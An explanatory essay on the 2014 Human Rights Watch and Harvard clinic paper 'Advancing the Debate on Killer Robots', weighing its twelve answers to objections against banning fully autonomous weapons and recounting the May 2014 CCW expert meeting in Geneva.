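# "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" (2014): the twelve arguments for a ban on fully autonomous weapons

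## The paper, its authors and the 2014 meeting in Geneva

*Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) is a 27-page paper by Human Rights Watch, an international advocacy organisation, and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, where students work on projects like this one under clinical instructors. It supports an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, which could select and fire on targets without meaningful human involvement. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots, and diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems. Both groups behind the paper want a preemptive ban, under which states would outlaw the development, production and use of the weapons before any army deployed them. The paper consists almost entirely of twelve objections to such a ban, each with an answer.

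The two organisations released the paper in Geneva on 13 May 2014, the opening day of the first multilateral meeting on fully autonomous weapons. The meeting took place under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members restrict or prohibit particular weapons and decide everything by consensus. Bonnie Docherty, who worked for both organisations, drafted the paper with three Harvard law students, Evelyn Kachaje, Joseph Klingler and Yukti Choudhary, according to the International Human Rights Clinic. Kachaje and Klingler also attended the talks.

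The paper's introduction makes three requests to governments. The first is to work toward a treaty prohibiting the weapons, and the second is to develop national policies in the meantime, including moratoria (temporary domestic bans). The third is to agree in November 2014 to move the CCW talks into a formal group of governmental experts, with a new protocol to the convention as the eventual aim. The third request is the most modest and the only one with a date, so it is the easiest to check.

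The paper came in the middle of a series. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the clinic had published *Losing Humanity*, which they describe as the first major civil society report on the topic. A year later came a memorandum for CCW delegates, Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), with four reasons for a new treaty:

- The weapons raise concerns under the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that leaves people protected by "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers a case.
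- Existing law deals with the use of weapons, while a treaty could also stop their development and production.
- A treaty could help close an accountability gap, in which an unlawful killing occurs and the law can hold no person responsible.
- The precautionary principle lets states act against a serious threat before the science is certain.

All four reappear in the May 2014 paper, in its answers to claims 7, 1, 6 and 8. The paper reused a good part of its material but organised it in a new way, around what opponents were saying. Human rights law has no claim of its own, probably because the same two organisations had published a separate report on it, *Shaking the Foundations*, the day before.

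Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), with Docherty again as lead writer, updated the paper and expanded its list of objections from twelve to sixteen. Five are new as separate entries: that the laws of war are the only relevant body of law, that moral concerns are irrelevant or solvable, that national weapons reviews are enough, that human control at the design and deployment stages is enough, and that states need a definition before they can do anything else. The 2014 paper had made the moral argument only as part of its answer to claim 9. Claim 4, on precautions in attack, has no counterpart in the 2016 list. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), weapons reviews, control at deployment and the missing definition all came up in Geneva in May 2014, and the longer list seems to be partly a reply to that meeting.

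### The twelve claims and the critics behind them

Every section of the paper has the same three parts. A "claim" states the objection in the drafters' own words, a "response" answers it in a sentence or two, and an "analysis" sets quotations from critics against the drafters' reasons. The analyses run from less than a page to about four pages. The claims are loosely ordered but fall fairly naturally under three questions. The numbers below are the paper's own.

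Could the weapons obey the laws of war, or do better than soldiers?

- Claim 2: Advances in artificial intelligence might let them comply with distinction and proportionality.
- Claim 3: Some uses would be lawful, so the weapons are not unlawful in themselves.
- Claim 4: The duty to take precautions would confine them to cases where they are the most humane option.
- Claim 5: They would be free of the emotions that lead soldiers astray.

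Is existing law enough?

- Claim 1: The laws of war are adequate, so a new treaty is unnecessary.
- Claim 6: Existing law can deal with accountability.
- Claim 7: The Martens Clause does not restrict the weapons.

Is a ban the right remedy, and could states achieve one?

- Claim 8: A ban is premature, because technology may fix the problems.
- Claim 9: A ban would sacrifice military and humanitarian benefits.
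- Claim 10: Regulation would work better.
- Claim 11: An international prohibition is unrealistic.
- Claim 12: A ban on development would hold back other valuable technology.

Claim 9 could belong in either the first group or the last, since it concerns both what the weapons might do well and the drawbacks of a ban.

The main text mostly refers to critics of a ban as "one critic" or "two authors" and names them in the footnotes. A handful of people supply most of the quotations. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, wrote "'Out of the Loop'", a 2013 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. They argue, roughly, that existing law already sets the right tests for any weapon, and that a human who programs and launches a machine remains answerable for it. Schmitt's reply to critics of such weapons, also from 2013, is the main source for claim 4.

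The policy case against a ban comes chiefly from two other lawyers, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. They expect autonomy to arrive "one small automated step at a time" and want codes of conduct to develop alongside it. They warn against developing these weapons with few or no constraints. They predict that someone will soon sell a system that shoots at whatever is firing a weapon and ignores the civilians nearby, which they consider illegal under existing law.

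Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the main source for the idea that machines without fear or anger might behave better than soldiers. "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" quotes his phrase "daunting problems" in reply to people who are optimistic about such machines. Arkin and Waxman spoke at the Geneva meeting, Arkin in a debate with the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

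The division between supporters and critics of a ban is a little less clear than the format suggests. In their answer to claim 5, the drafters rely on the author Armin Krishnan for evidence that humans are reluctant to kill. In a footnote under claim 10, they cite him as a critic who thinks a general ban is probably not the best option.

### Four rules

Most of the argument concerns international humanitarian law, which limits how armed conflict may be fought and whom it may harm. Four of the law's requirements recur throughout.

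Distinction is the rule that attackers must tell lawful targets from civilians and from fighters who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier who sees a man crossing a field with something long on his shoulder has to judge whether it is a rifle or a hoe. If it is a rifle and the man drops it and raises his hands, he is no longer a lawful target. Human Rights Watch and IHRC point out in their 2013 memorandum that many fighters now wear no uniform, so soldiers must identify them by conduct rather than appearance.

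The proportionality rule forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, but no formula determines what is excessive. Flattening a house to kill one sniper would very likely break the rule if three families were sheltering in the cellar. Striking an army's headquarters next door might be lawful even if it endangered the same families.

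The duty to take precautions in attack requires commanders to take all feasible steps, including in their choice of weapon, to avoid or minimise civilian harm. For example, if an air force can destroy a bridge equally easily at rush hour or at three in the morning, it should choose three in the morning.

A weapons review is a state's legal check of a new weapon before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to determine whether using the weapon would "in some or all circumstances" be unlawful. Lawyers reviewing a new missile might ask whether a crew can aim it at a specific military target. If not, the army should not buy it. The review takes place long before any attack, while the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern the attack itself. Much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons is over how far a judgment made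 in advance can replace one made during the attack.

### Do the weapons already exist?

Human Rights Watch and IHRC state on the first page of the 2014 paper that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", while Anderson and Waxman write that some do. Each side has its facts right but defines the term differently.

Anderson and Waxman use the definition in a Pentagon directive of November 2012, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". They count the American Patriot and Phalanx anti-missile systems and Israel's Iron Dome as autonomous by this definition. Human operators switch these systems on and can override them, but don't have to approve each shot. Anderson and Waxman add that a lethal sentry robot from South Korea was reportedly nearly ready.

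The 2014 paper contains two definitions that do not cover the same weapons. The introduction describes weapons that fire "without meaningful human involvement". The answer to claim 12, which explains how narrow the ban would be, describes machines that fire "without human intervention". Both definitions exclude a remote-controlled drone, because a person gives the order to fire, and both include a machine that an army sends out with no communications link to find its own targets. Phalanx is harder to classify. After activation it can fire with no human intervention, so the definition under claim 12 seems to include it. The introduction's definition includes it only if switching it on and standing by to override it does not count as meaningful involvement. The drafters must think it does count, because they say that fully autonomous weapons do not exist.

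Their earlier memorandum helps a little by sorting weapons into those with a human in the loop (a person orders each use of force), on the loop (a person supervises and can override) and out of the loop (no human input). It counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. The refinement is sensible, but it makes the existing cases harder to dismiss. Ships have automatic missile defences because, as Anderson and Waxman note, human decisions are too slow to deal with several fast missiles at once. A sailor with only a second or two to override such a system may have little control over it.

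Anderson and Waxman partly supply a better answer for the drafters. Elsewhere in their essay they distinguish automation, which carries out programmed sequences in a controlled environment, from autonomy, in which a machine adapts to changing and unpredictable surroundings. By that standard an anti-missile gun looks more automatic than autonomous. Human Rights Watch drew a similar line in 2016, treating missile defence as a job for automatic systems. Its report also changed "without human intervention" in claim 12 to "without meaningful human control". This looks like a correction, and one was needed because a treaty with the earlier wording would have covered defensive weapons already in service, and to that extent would not have been preemptive. The later wording excludes those weapons, but it relies mostly on the word "meaningful", which nobody has defined.

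### The meeting of 13–16 May 2014

Delegates in Geneva had the same difficulty defining autonomous weapons. Most regarded them as future weapons, while Arkin told them that autonomous weapons, broadly defined, already existed. The US delegation saw "no clean dividing lines" between degrees of autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested that delegates stop looking for such a line and examine who or what performs the critical functions, above all selecting and attacking targets. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador who chaired the meeting, reported that most delegations thought it too early to agree on a definition.

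Mary Wareham's account of the four days is the fullest, but it is not neutral. She worked for Human Rights Watch and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition behind the call for a ban, and her notes came partly from Docherty, Klingler and Kachaje. The number of states attending is uncertain, though the difference matters little. Wareham gives 87 in her overview and 86 a few pages later (74 parties and signatories plus 12 observers). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge*, written as the meeting closed, also gives 87, but its breakdown adds up to 83. Simon-Michel added four states to the participant list on the last day, which might explain the gap between 83 and 87, but not the figure of 86. UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) reports only "record attendance".

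Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. No state vigorously defended the weapons, according to Wareham, although the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of their possible advantages. US officials called talk of a ban "premature", the Arms Control Association reported in *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*.

Austria proposed a moratorium on testing and development, which was closer to the paper's second request. Boulanin and Grip describe the proposal in *Humanitarian arms control*, a section of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook and a useful check on the campaign's version. Spain thought the moratorium premature without an agreed scope. France objected that it would hamper civilian research, which is roughly claim 12.

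The main common ground was that humans should keep meaningful control over targeting and attack decisions. Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom spoke in favour of the idea. The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate" levels of human judgment, and India also seemed hesitant. Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the technical session, found a widespread view that some sort of human control should remain, but no clear account of what it should look like.

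The meeting produced no agreed text, only a four-page report that the chair issued on his own responsibility. Simon-Michel listed four options that delegates had raised: exchanging information, developing best practices, a moratorium on research, and a preemptive ban. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favoured a ban, reported in *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* that most states wanted more discussion before choosing any of them. Wareham describes her own campaign's call for a ban as central to the deliberations. Her claim concerns the call in general, so it is not evidence that the twelve answers changed any government's mind.

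The CCW states did not set up a formal group by the date the paper requested. In November 2014 they approved another informal meeting, of five days, for April 2015, while Russia doubted that it was wise to continue at all (Boulanin and Grip). A third informal meeting followed in April 2016, and at the end of that year Human Rights Watch was still asking for the formal group. In November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the CCW states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

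## Could the weapons obey the laws of war, or do better than soldiers?

Claims 2, 5 and 9 compare machines with soldiers. Critics of a ban think that software might one day follow the laws of war (claim 2), that it would do so without fear or anger (claim 5), and that a ban could therefore lead to more deaths (claim 9). Human Rights Watch and IHRC reply that machines will probably never follow the rules reliably, and that a machine without anger would also lack mercy. They also object on moral grounds to machines deciding who dies, even if the machines turn out to be good at it.

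### Claim 2: recognising a lawful target

Schmitt (2013), one of the critics, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that military sensors can already measure an object's shape and speed, identify what it is made of, listen to it and intercept its radio signals. They can also watch a target for a long time, until it is relatively isolated. Schmitt thinks programmers could in theory turn such data into a number measuring doubt about a target. A body small enough to be a child's would raise the number, a fired gun would lower it, and the machine would hold fire above a set level. He admits that the level would be difficult to choose, because the law tolerates more doubt in a fierce battle than on a quiet street.

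"Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" accepts that sensors and processing will improve, but objects that applying the rule of distinction often means gauging intention from tone of voice, facial expression and body language. It argues that humans can do this because they can identify with other humans, but that machines "must be programmed in advance" and so cannot cope with behaviour nobody foresaw.

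Schmitt has two decent replies. First, much modern combat doesn't involve reading faces. Pilots routinely fire at aircraft too far away to see, and nobody seriously calls their missiles unlawful for that reason. Second, human perception also fails. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

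These are good reasons to distrust human perception, but they give less support for removing humans from the decision to fire. On the Vincennes, the instruments were correct and the crew misread them. A clearer display, or a computer check on the order to fire, might have saved the airliner without any autonomous weapon.

The premise about advance programming was already doubtful in 2014, because in 2013 Anderson and Waxman had described systems that would learn the common features of lawful targets from samples. Image recognition now generally works this way. Developers show a system many labelled pictures, and it adjusts itself until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write a rule for what a rifle looks like. A weaker version of the premise still holds, because training usually takes place before the mission, on examples that somebody chose, and the system may fail on things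 unlike those examples. An enemy has good reason to present it with such things. But soldiers also train in advance, and experiments would be needed to compare how well the two cope with surprise.

Israel's delegation made a similar point at the Geneva meeting. According to Wareham, it called the claim that autonomous weapons could "never" reach certain capabilities "unfounded" and asked delegates to keep an open mind about the next 10 to 30 years. Israel was right to object to "never". "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" qualifies the word with "likely", but it still predicts a permanent limit, based mostly on what machines could not do at the time. However, doubting that prediction does not show that the weapons will reach those capabilities. The British delegation said that the technology "is not there and may never be".

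Arkin and Sharkey debated the same uncertainty on the first afternoon, disagreeing more about what research could achieve than about the machines of 2014. Sharkey said that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to apply distinction, and that nobody could know what would happen when different devices met in battle. Arkin called the human "the weakest point in the kill chain" and thought that well-designed robots could save civilian lives. He considered a ban premature, but said that nobody should deploy the weapons unless they could comply with the law, and supported a moratorium in the meantime.

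### What the recognition tests measure

In *Beyond the Ban*, a 2022 article, Trabucco and Heller criticize both sides of the debate for studying the limits of machines and neglecting those of soldiers. In one of their cases, American soldiers in Afghanistan saw people cutting grass with sickles in an area where fighters had attacked before. The soldiers mistook them for men because they weren't wearing their headscarves, which they were using to carry the grass, and mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one girl and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old.

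Fear may have contributed, but Trabucco and Heller also emphasise more ordinary causes of error, such as noise, heat, lack of sleep and doing two things at once. People who expect to see an enemy tend to see one. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too. Soldiers also mistake their own side for the enemy. Of the 35 American armoured vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War, American forces had destroyed 27.

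Machines don't get tired, but they make other mistakes. Trabucco and Heller rate them as better than people at observing, poor at recognising objects in dense cities, and weakest at judgment. The most impressive figure they cite is for PatScan, a security system that checks people for weapons as they pass through a doorway or turnstile and identifies the type of weapon with nearly 95 percent accuracy. Their assessment describes the technology as it was in 2022, so it is a better guide to the kind of problem machines have than to what the best systems can do in 2026.

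Finding weapons is much easier at a doorway than on a battlefield, because people pass through a doorway at a known distance and usually with no smoke in the way. Finding a weapon also doesn't reliably identify a lawful target, since a surrendering soldier may still have a rifle on his back and a fighter may have hidden his.

Even an accurate detector can also pick out mostly unarmed people when few people in a crowd are armed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector is right about 95 percent of armed people and 95 percent of unarmed people, and that it scans a crowd of 1,000 in which 20 are armed. It would identify 19 of the armed people correctly but also mistake 49 unarmed people for armed ones, so about 72 percent of the people it picked out would be unarmed. An accuracy score is therefore a poor guide to civilian deaths unless the test crowd resembles the real one.

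Trabucco and Heller suggest letting machines attack only unquestionably lawful targets. Anderson and Waxman expect responsible states to begin with similarly simple rules, such as forbidding a weapon to fire if it detects any human within a set distance of the target. Such a rule would probably work for tanks in open country if the sensors detect the people nearby. But this is a much weaker claim than saying that machines can apply the principle of distinction, because the rule leaves the hard cases to humans.

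### Claim 2: weighing civilian harm

Proportionality requires two estimates and then a comparison between them, and the drafters doubt that machines could manage any of it.

Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop* (2013), are confident that software could estimate civilian harm. American forces already use the collateral damage estimate methodology, which takes account of a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that people are inside. *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* replies that a machine that cannot reliably identify civilians cannot work out how many an attack would hurt. This objection has some force for people in the open, but the existing procedure also relies on probabilities, so for buildings a machine might do no worse than officers do now.

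Military advantage is harder to estimate because it changes with circumstances. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attack on a command post that kills five civilians brings more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" concludes that no programmer could foresee enough situations. Schmitt and Thurnher would have people set limits beforehand, such as one civilian death for destroying one enemy tank during intense fighting. The limits would have to be very cautious or adjustable. Later systems might raise a limit themselves if they found a group of tanks, which would pose a greater threat than one.

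The comparison is the hardest part. The usual test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack, and the drafters argue that reasonableness is partly an ethical matter and has no objective definition. Anderson and Waxman agree that it is partly ethical, but suggest that a machine might learn from examples of human judgments. Learning from data helps less here than it does with recognition, because developers can check whether a machine has correctly identified a rifle in a photograph, but have no agreed answer against which to check a proportionality judgment. A system trained on commanders' decisions would learn what commanders had done, including their mistakes.

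Schmitt and Thurnher also think machines are unlikely to make such subjective judgments for the foreseeable future, but they argue that machines won't need to, because humans will already have made them.

### Deploying a weapon and attacking with it

On this view, a commander exercises the human judgment the law requires, only earlier than usual, by considering what an autonomous weapon can detect, what limits its programmers have set and what the area is like before launching it. "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" objects that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack. The commander has to rely on the manufacturer's predictions, and no person is judging the situation at the moment of firing.

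In an invented example, a commander releases a flying weapon to hunt tanks along a country road for 40 minutes. A surveillance drone has just shown that the road is empty, and the programmed limit is one civilian death per tank. Twenty minutes later, a bus arrives with thirty people fleeing a nearby town, and five minutes after that the weapon finds a tank beside the bus. If its sensors detect the passengers, it holds fire, perhaps more dependably than a frightened soldier would. But if the bus windows have curtains and the sensors register only the driver, the weapon fires because one civilian death is within the limit.

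Schmitt and Thurnher would ask whether the commander acted reasonably at 9:00. They explain that the legality of an attack depends on what the attacker reasonably expected. Someone who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and unpredictably causes fifteen has not broken the rule, so long as five was not excessive. If the commander had no reason to expect a bus, thirty-one people could die without the rule being broken. The drafters would ask whether the decision was reasonable at 9:25, when a person who saw the bus arrive would probably have waited.

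Both positions have weaknesses. Ordinary missiles also leave a gap between the human decision and the explosion, so a gap alone cannot make a weapon unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher mention a cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. But a person has chosen where that missile is going, whereas the weapon in the example chooses its own target after the human has stopped looking.

Schmitt and Thurnher accept a duty to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm will be excessive. This duty creates a difficulty for them because, when nobody is watching the road, no person can see that the harm will be excessive, and the machine will cancel only if it detects something that its limits cover.

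"Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" comes close to solving the problem when it argues that the longer the time since the last human programming, the greater the risk of unexpected results and the less reasonable the decision to use the weapon. Twenty-five minutes might be too long on a road that refugees could use but acceptable over empty sea. This seems a better test than whether a human is "in the loop", and it takes the paper's concern seriously. But it supports strict limits on time and area, which fall short of the ban the paper proposes.

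### Claim 5: fear, anger and mercy

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* makes the fullest argument for robot soldiers without emotions. It relies heavily on a 2006 US military survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Soldiers and marines with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

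Arkin gives six reasons why robots might do better:

- They need not protect themselves, so they can wait before shooting.
- They will have better sensors than humans.
- Designers can leave out fear and anger.
- They need not force new information into an expected story, as the Vincennes crew may have done.
- They can combine information from many sources faster.
- They could report crimes by the soldiers beside them.

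Several of these benefits do not require full autonomy. The remote operator of an armed drone is also out of danger, can wait before firing, and can use the same sensors. A robot could report crimes without being armed. Autonomy itself adds speed and a final decision unaffected by human moods or expectations. Arkin replies that distance can numb remote operators to the fact that they are killing people.

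Human Rights Watch and IHRC concede that fear and anger can lead to attacks on civilians. They argue that compassion and a reluctance to kill also protect people, and that a machine would have neither. Schmitt calls this reliance on emotion "empirically suspect" and points to Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur.

Some of the evidence in "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" is suspect. In a footnote, the paper cites S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army officer who wrote in 1947 that usually only 15 to 20 percent of American troops in the Second World War would fire at the enemy. It attributes this to an innate hesitancy to kill rather than to cowardice, because many of those who held their fire took other risks, such as rescuing comrades. Arkin uses Marshall for almost the opposite purpose, to show how hard it is to make humans fight. The two accounts disagree even on the size of Marshall's sample, which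 is "thousands" of soldiers in the 2014 paper and 400 men in Arkin's article.

Marshall's figure probably deserves no weight. Roger Spiller, a military historian, examined the surviving field notebooks in the 1980s and found no sign of the calculations that such a figure would require. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews could not remember him asking who had fired.

The drafters' remaining evidence is that American Civil War soldiers loaded their rifles repeatedly without firing, and that nineteenth-century French troops shot into the air. They take all of this from one book, *On Killing* by Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger. The evidence concerns reluctance to kill enemy soldiers, who are lawful targets, but the drafters call it "reasonable to assume" that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill civilians. That may be true of most soldiers, but the Iraq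 survey is a reason not to assume it.

Their better argument, which doesn't depend on statistics, is that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, while a leader with autonomous weapons would not have that worry. Schmitt's examples don't refute this, because refusal can still matter elsewhere even though many killers in Rwanda obeyed. Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians includes forcing a population to comply and gaining a strategic advantage, which are policies that a machine without anger could still carry out. Wareham reports that the political scientist Heather Roff made a similar point in Geneva, arguing that a robot would not necessarily prevent wartime rape, because rape is often state policy.

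### Claim 9: the benefits a ban would give up

Critics of a ban expect autonomous weapons to protect soldiers, react faster and kill fewer civilians. "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" answers the first point well by noting that armed drones already keep their operators away from danger while a human decides when to fire. But these drones depend on a radio link. Anderson and Waxman note that an enemy could jam or hack the link, and that one response is to cut it and let the machine act alone.

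"Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" warns that combat too fast for human operators, which Schmitt and Thurnher had predicted, "could rapidly spiral out of control". The paper offers no case or model of this, and the prediction it quotes is about the pace of fighting, not about escalation. It is still easy to imagine two automated forces reacting to each other's errors before anyone could intervene. That possibility is a reason for caution, but it is hardly enough to show that the danger outweighs the benefits.

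Possibly saving civilian lives is the most important of the three benefits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a commander could destroy a target with a piloted aircraft, which would be expected to kill ten civilians, or with an autonomous weapon, which would be expected to kill three. If the target is important enough, both attacks may be lawful. Under a ban, the commander would use the aircraft, and seven more civilians would die. Schmitt and Thurnher make this argument without the numbers and conclude that a ban could put civilians at greater risk.

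The moral objection applies even if machines someday make better decisions than humans. The drafters argue that giving machines power over life and death would still be deeply wrong. They quote Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality". Peter Asaro, a philosopher who spoke at the Geneva meeting, argued that the laws of war depend on people recognising that those they are about to kill are human, and that a machine cannot consider the value of a life.

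The drafters rely heavily on the fact that people across cultures find the idea of fully autonomous weapons disturbing, which they think should "trump" any benefit. Canada's delegation doubted this "ugh factor" because it might differ between societies and fade as people became used to civilian robots. Anderson and Waxman also expect driverless cars and robot surgery to change attitudes. The analogy is imperfect because a weapon, unlike a car, may be working as intended when it kills someone.

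There is also a moral objection to refusing a weapon that would spare civilians. In The New Republic's *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*, Anderson and Waxman write that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains". Trabucco and Heller argue that if machines ever complied with the law better than soldiers, a ban would mean preferring "more death to less death" simply because humans were doing the killing. Arkin (2016), in *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant*, argues against Human Rights Watch by comparing the case for such robots to the organisation's own stance on precision-guided munitions in cities. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, instead defend the weapons within just war theory, which does not simply add up harms and benefits.

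This reply is a strong objection to a principle that would outweigh any number of civilian deaths, and the drafters come close to stating such a principle. A family being bombed gains little from knowing that a person chose the target. But the reply assumes that the weapon really does spare civilians and that an army would use it as carefully as its advocates imagine. Arkin would allow such weapons only in limited circumstances, including specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter.

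Trabucco and Heller mostly compare autonomous weapons with a tired soldier relying on his own eyes. A fairer comparison is with a rested operator who has the same sensors and software and the power to refuse. If that operator would spare nearly as many civilians, keeping a human in charge of the decision has little downside. The downside is greater when an attack is too fast for any operator to respond or the radio link is lost.

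## Is existing law enough?

A ban on autonomous weapons might be unnecessary even if they sometimes kill the wrong people, because the laws of war already forbid unlawful attacks with any weapon. Claims 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 all start from this idea. Critics argue that these laws make a new treaty pointless, permit some uses of the weapons and restrict the rest, and still allow someone to be prosecuted when something goes wrong. They also argue that the Martens Clause adds nothing to these laws.

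### Claim 1: what a treaty would add

Schmitt argues that if autonomous weapons cannot meet the legal standards, they are already unlawful under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A ban would then repeat existing law. If the weapons can meet the standards, a ban would outlaw something that breaks no other rule.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC reply that a treaty would be clearer than existing law, because every country would have the same rule and lawyers would have fewer cases to decide one by one. It would cover development and production as well as use, and so might prevent an arms race and keep the weapons from governments and armed groups that care little for the law. It would also stigmatize the weapons, and the two groups expect this stigma to influence even states that don't join. They add that governments have made separate treaties on chemical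 weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, although the general rules already applied to all of them. Belarus said more bluntly in Geneva that if existing law were enough, states could disband the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's forum for negotiating arms treaties.

The point about development is the strongest, and the best evidence for it comes from the critics. *Out of the Loop* explains that American lawyers reviewing a weapon under US Air Force guidance ask whether a specific rule forbids it, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether it can be directed at a particular military target. They don't normally consider proportionality or precautions, because both depend on the circumstances of an attack. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore doubt that reviews will impede the development of autonomous weapons as a class. Members of Additional Protocol I must at least begin the review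 during development. The United States is not a member and has to review a weapon only before using it, though its own policy also requires an earlier review. An army could probably build and stockpile these weapons under existing law, which would restrict it mainly when a commander wanted to launch one.

The argument that a treaty would bring clarity is less convincing, because a treaty is only as clear as its main term. States that cannot agree on what makes human control "meaningful" would still have to argue about individual weapons. In its answer to claim 1, "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" predicts that a treaty would stigmatize the weapons, but it gives no evidence.

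In Geneva on 14 May 2014, three invited lawyers discussed whether existing law was adequate, and by Wareham's account all three broadly sided with the critics. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy called existing law "adequate" and suggested that states write guidance for weapons reviews. Waxman called a ban "not only unnecessary, but inappropriate". Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva thought that computers might one day be able to tell civilians from fighters. He thought that lawyers should work out how the existing rules apply to such machines, and that the machines would have to be predictable.

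Docherty replied for Human Rights Watch that other legal experts disagreed with the panel. She called the weapons' inability to comply with the law "a major problem" and new law "the best solution". Her complaint about the panel was fair, but the rest of her reply is vulnerable to Schmitt's argument, because existing law already forbids armies to use a weapon that cannot comply. She would have made a stronger case by pointing to the gap in the rules on development. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made a more damaging criticism, that the panellists had relied on "many assumptions and unknowns".

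Governments were divided as well. The British delegation said the weapons would not exist in "a legal vacuum", and the American delegation did not see how customary principles would prohibit autonomy. Sweden thought existing law effectively ruled the weapons out for the time being. Pakistan found it "highly debatable" to apply rules made for ordinary weapons to "a killing machine". In November 2026, by Løvold's account, Russia and the United States were the states blocking new legal rules. Their opposition doesn't prove that either considers existing law sufficient, because a government may also oppose a treaty to keep its options open.

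### Claim 3: unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt accuses Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A soldier who shoots a civilian with a rifle is using a lawful weapon unlawfully, whereas biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. Apart from specific prohibitions like the one on biological weapons, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it is of a nature to cause needless suffering, if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or if nobody can control its effects.

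Schmitt and Thurnher argue that autonomy in itself has none of these results. A gun that selects its own targets causes no worse wounds than one aimed by a soldier. A machine that is bad at recognising civilians could still be lawful where there are none and, as Schmitt remarks, "[n]ot every battlespace contains civilians". Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who also spoke in Geneva, gives the more dramatic example of an attack on mobile launchers carrying nuclear missiles when millions of lives are at stake.

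"Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" argues by analogy to cluster munitions that a "small chance of lawful use" should not prevent a ban. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Before states adopted a treaty against them in 2008, defenders of the weapons often described a lawful strike on a lone military target in an otherwise empty desert. In practice, armies used them widely in populated areas.

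This is a policy argument, and it does not answer Schmitt's legal point. If anything, the analogy supports him, because the general rules had not outlawed cluster munitions altogether, which is why states needed a new treaty. States can still prohibit a weapon that has some lawful uses, and they have done so before. But the drafters need to show that autonomous weapons would spread from the desert to the town as cluster munitions did, and one precedent only suggests that they would.

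Heather Roff raised a further doubt at the Geneva meeting, arguing that no space is truly unoccupied and that armies may not be able to isolate fighting at sea or in the air from everything else. Israel's delegation was more confident, saying that humans could limit a system to certain territory, targets and tasks, and program it to wait for instructions when the situation was unclear. No cluster bomb can do that, but an army that writes such limits into its software can also remove them, and would be most tempted to do so when losing.

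### Claim 4: would the duty of precautions keep the weapons in check?

Schmitt also relies on the duty to take precautions. He argues that an army could not lawfully use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. The army would also have to improve the machine's information where feasible, for instance by first sending a surveillance drone to narrow down the enemy's position. On this view, the law would largely limit autonomous weapons to cases where they were the most humane effective option, and a ban would prevent their use in those cases.

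The duty is looser than this suggests, and Schmitt concedes that there is "a fair degree of elasticity" in applying it. His version requires using a human-controlled alternative instead of the autonomous weapon only if that alternative is available and does not put its operator at significant risk. An air force that had replaced most of its crewed aircraft with autonomous ones would often have no such alternative. It could fully comply and still kill more civilians than it would have with its old fleet.

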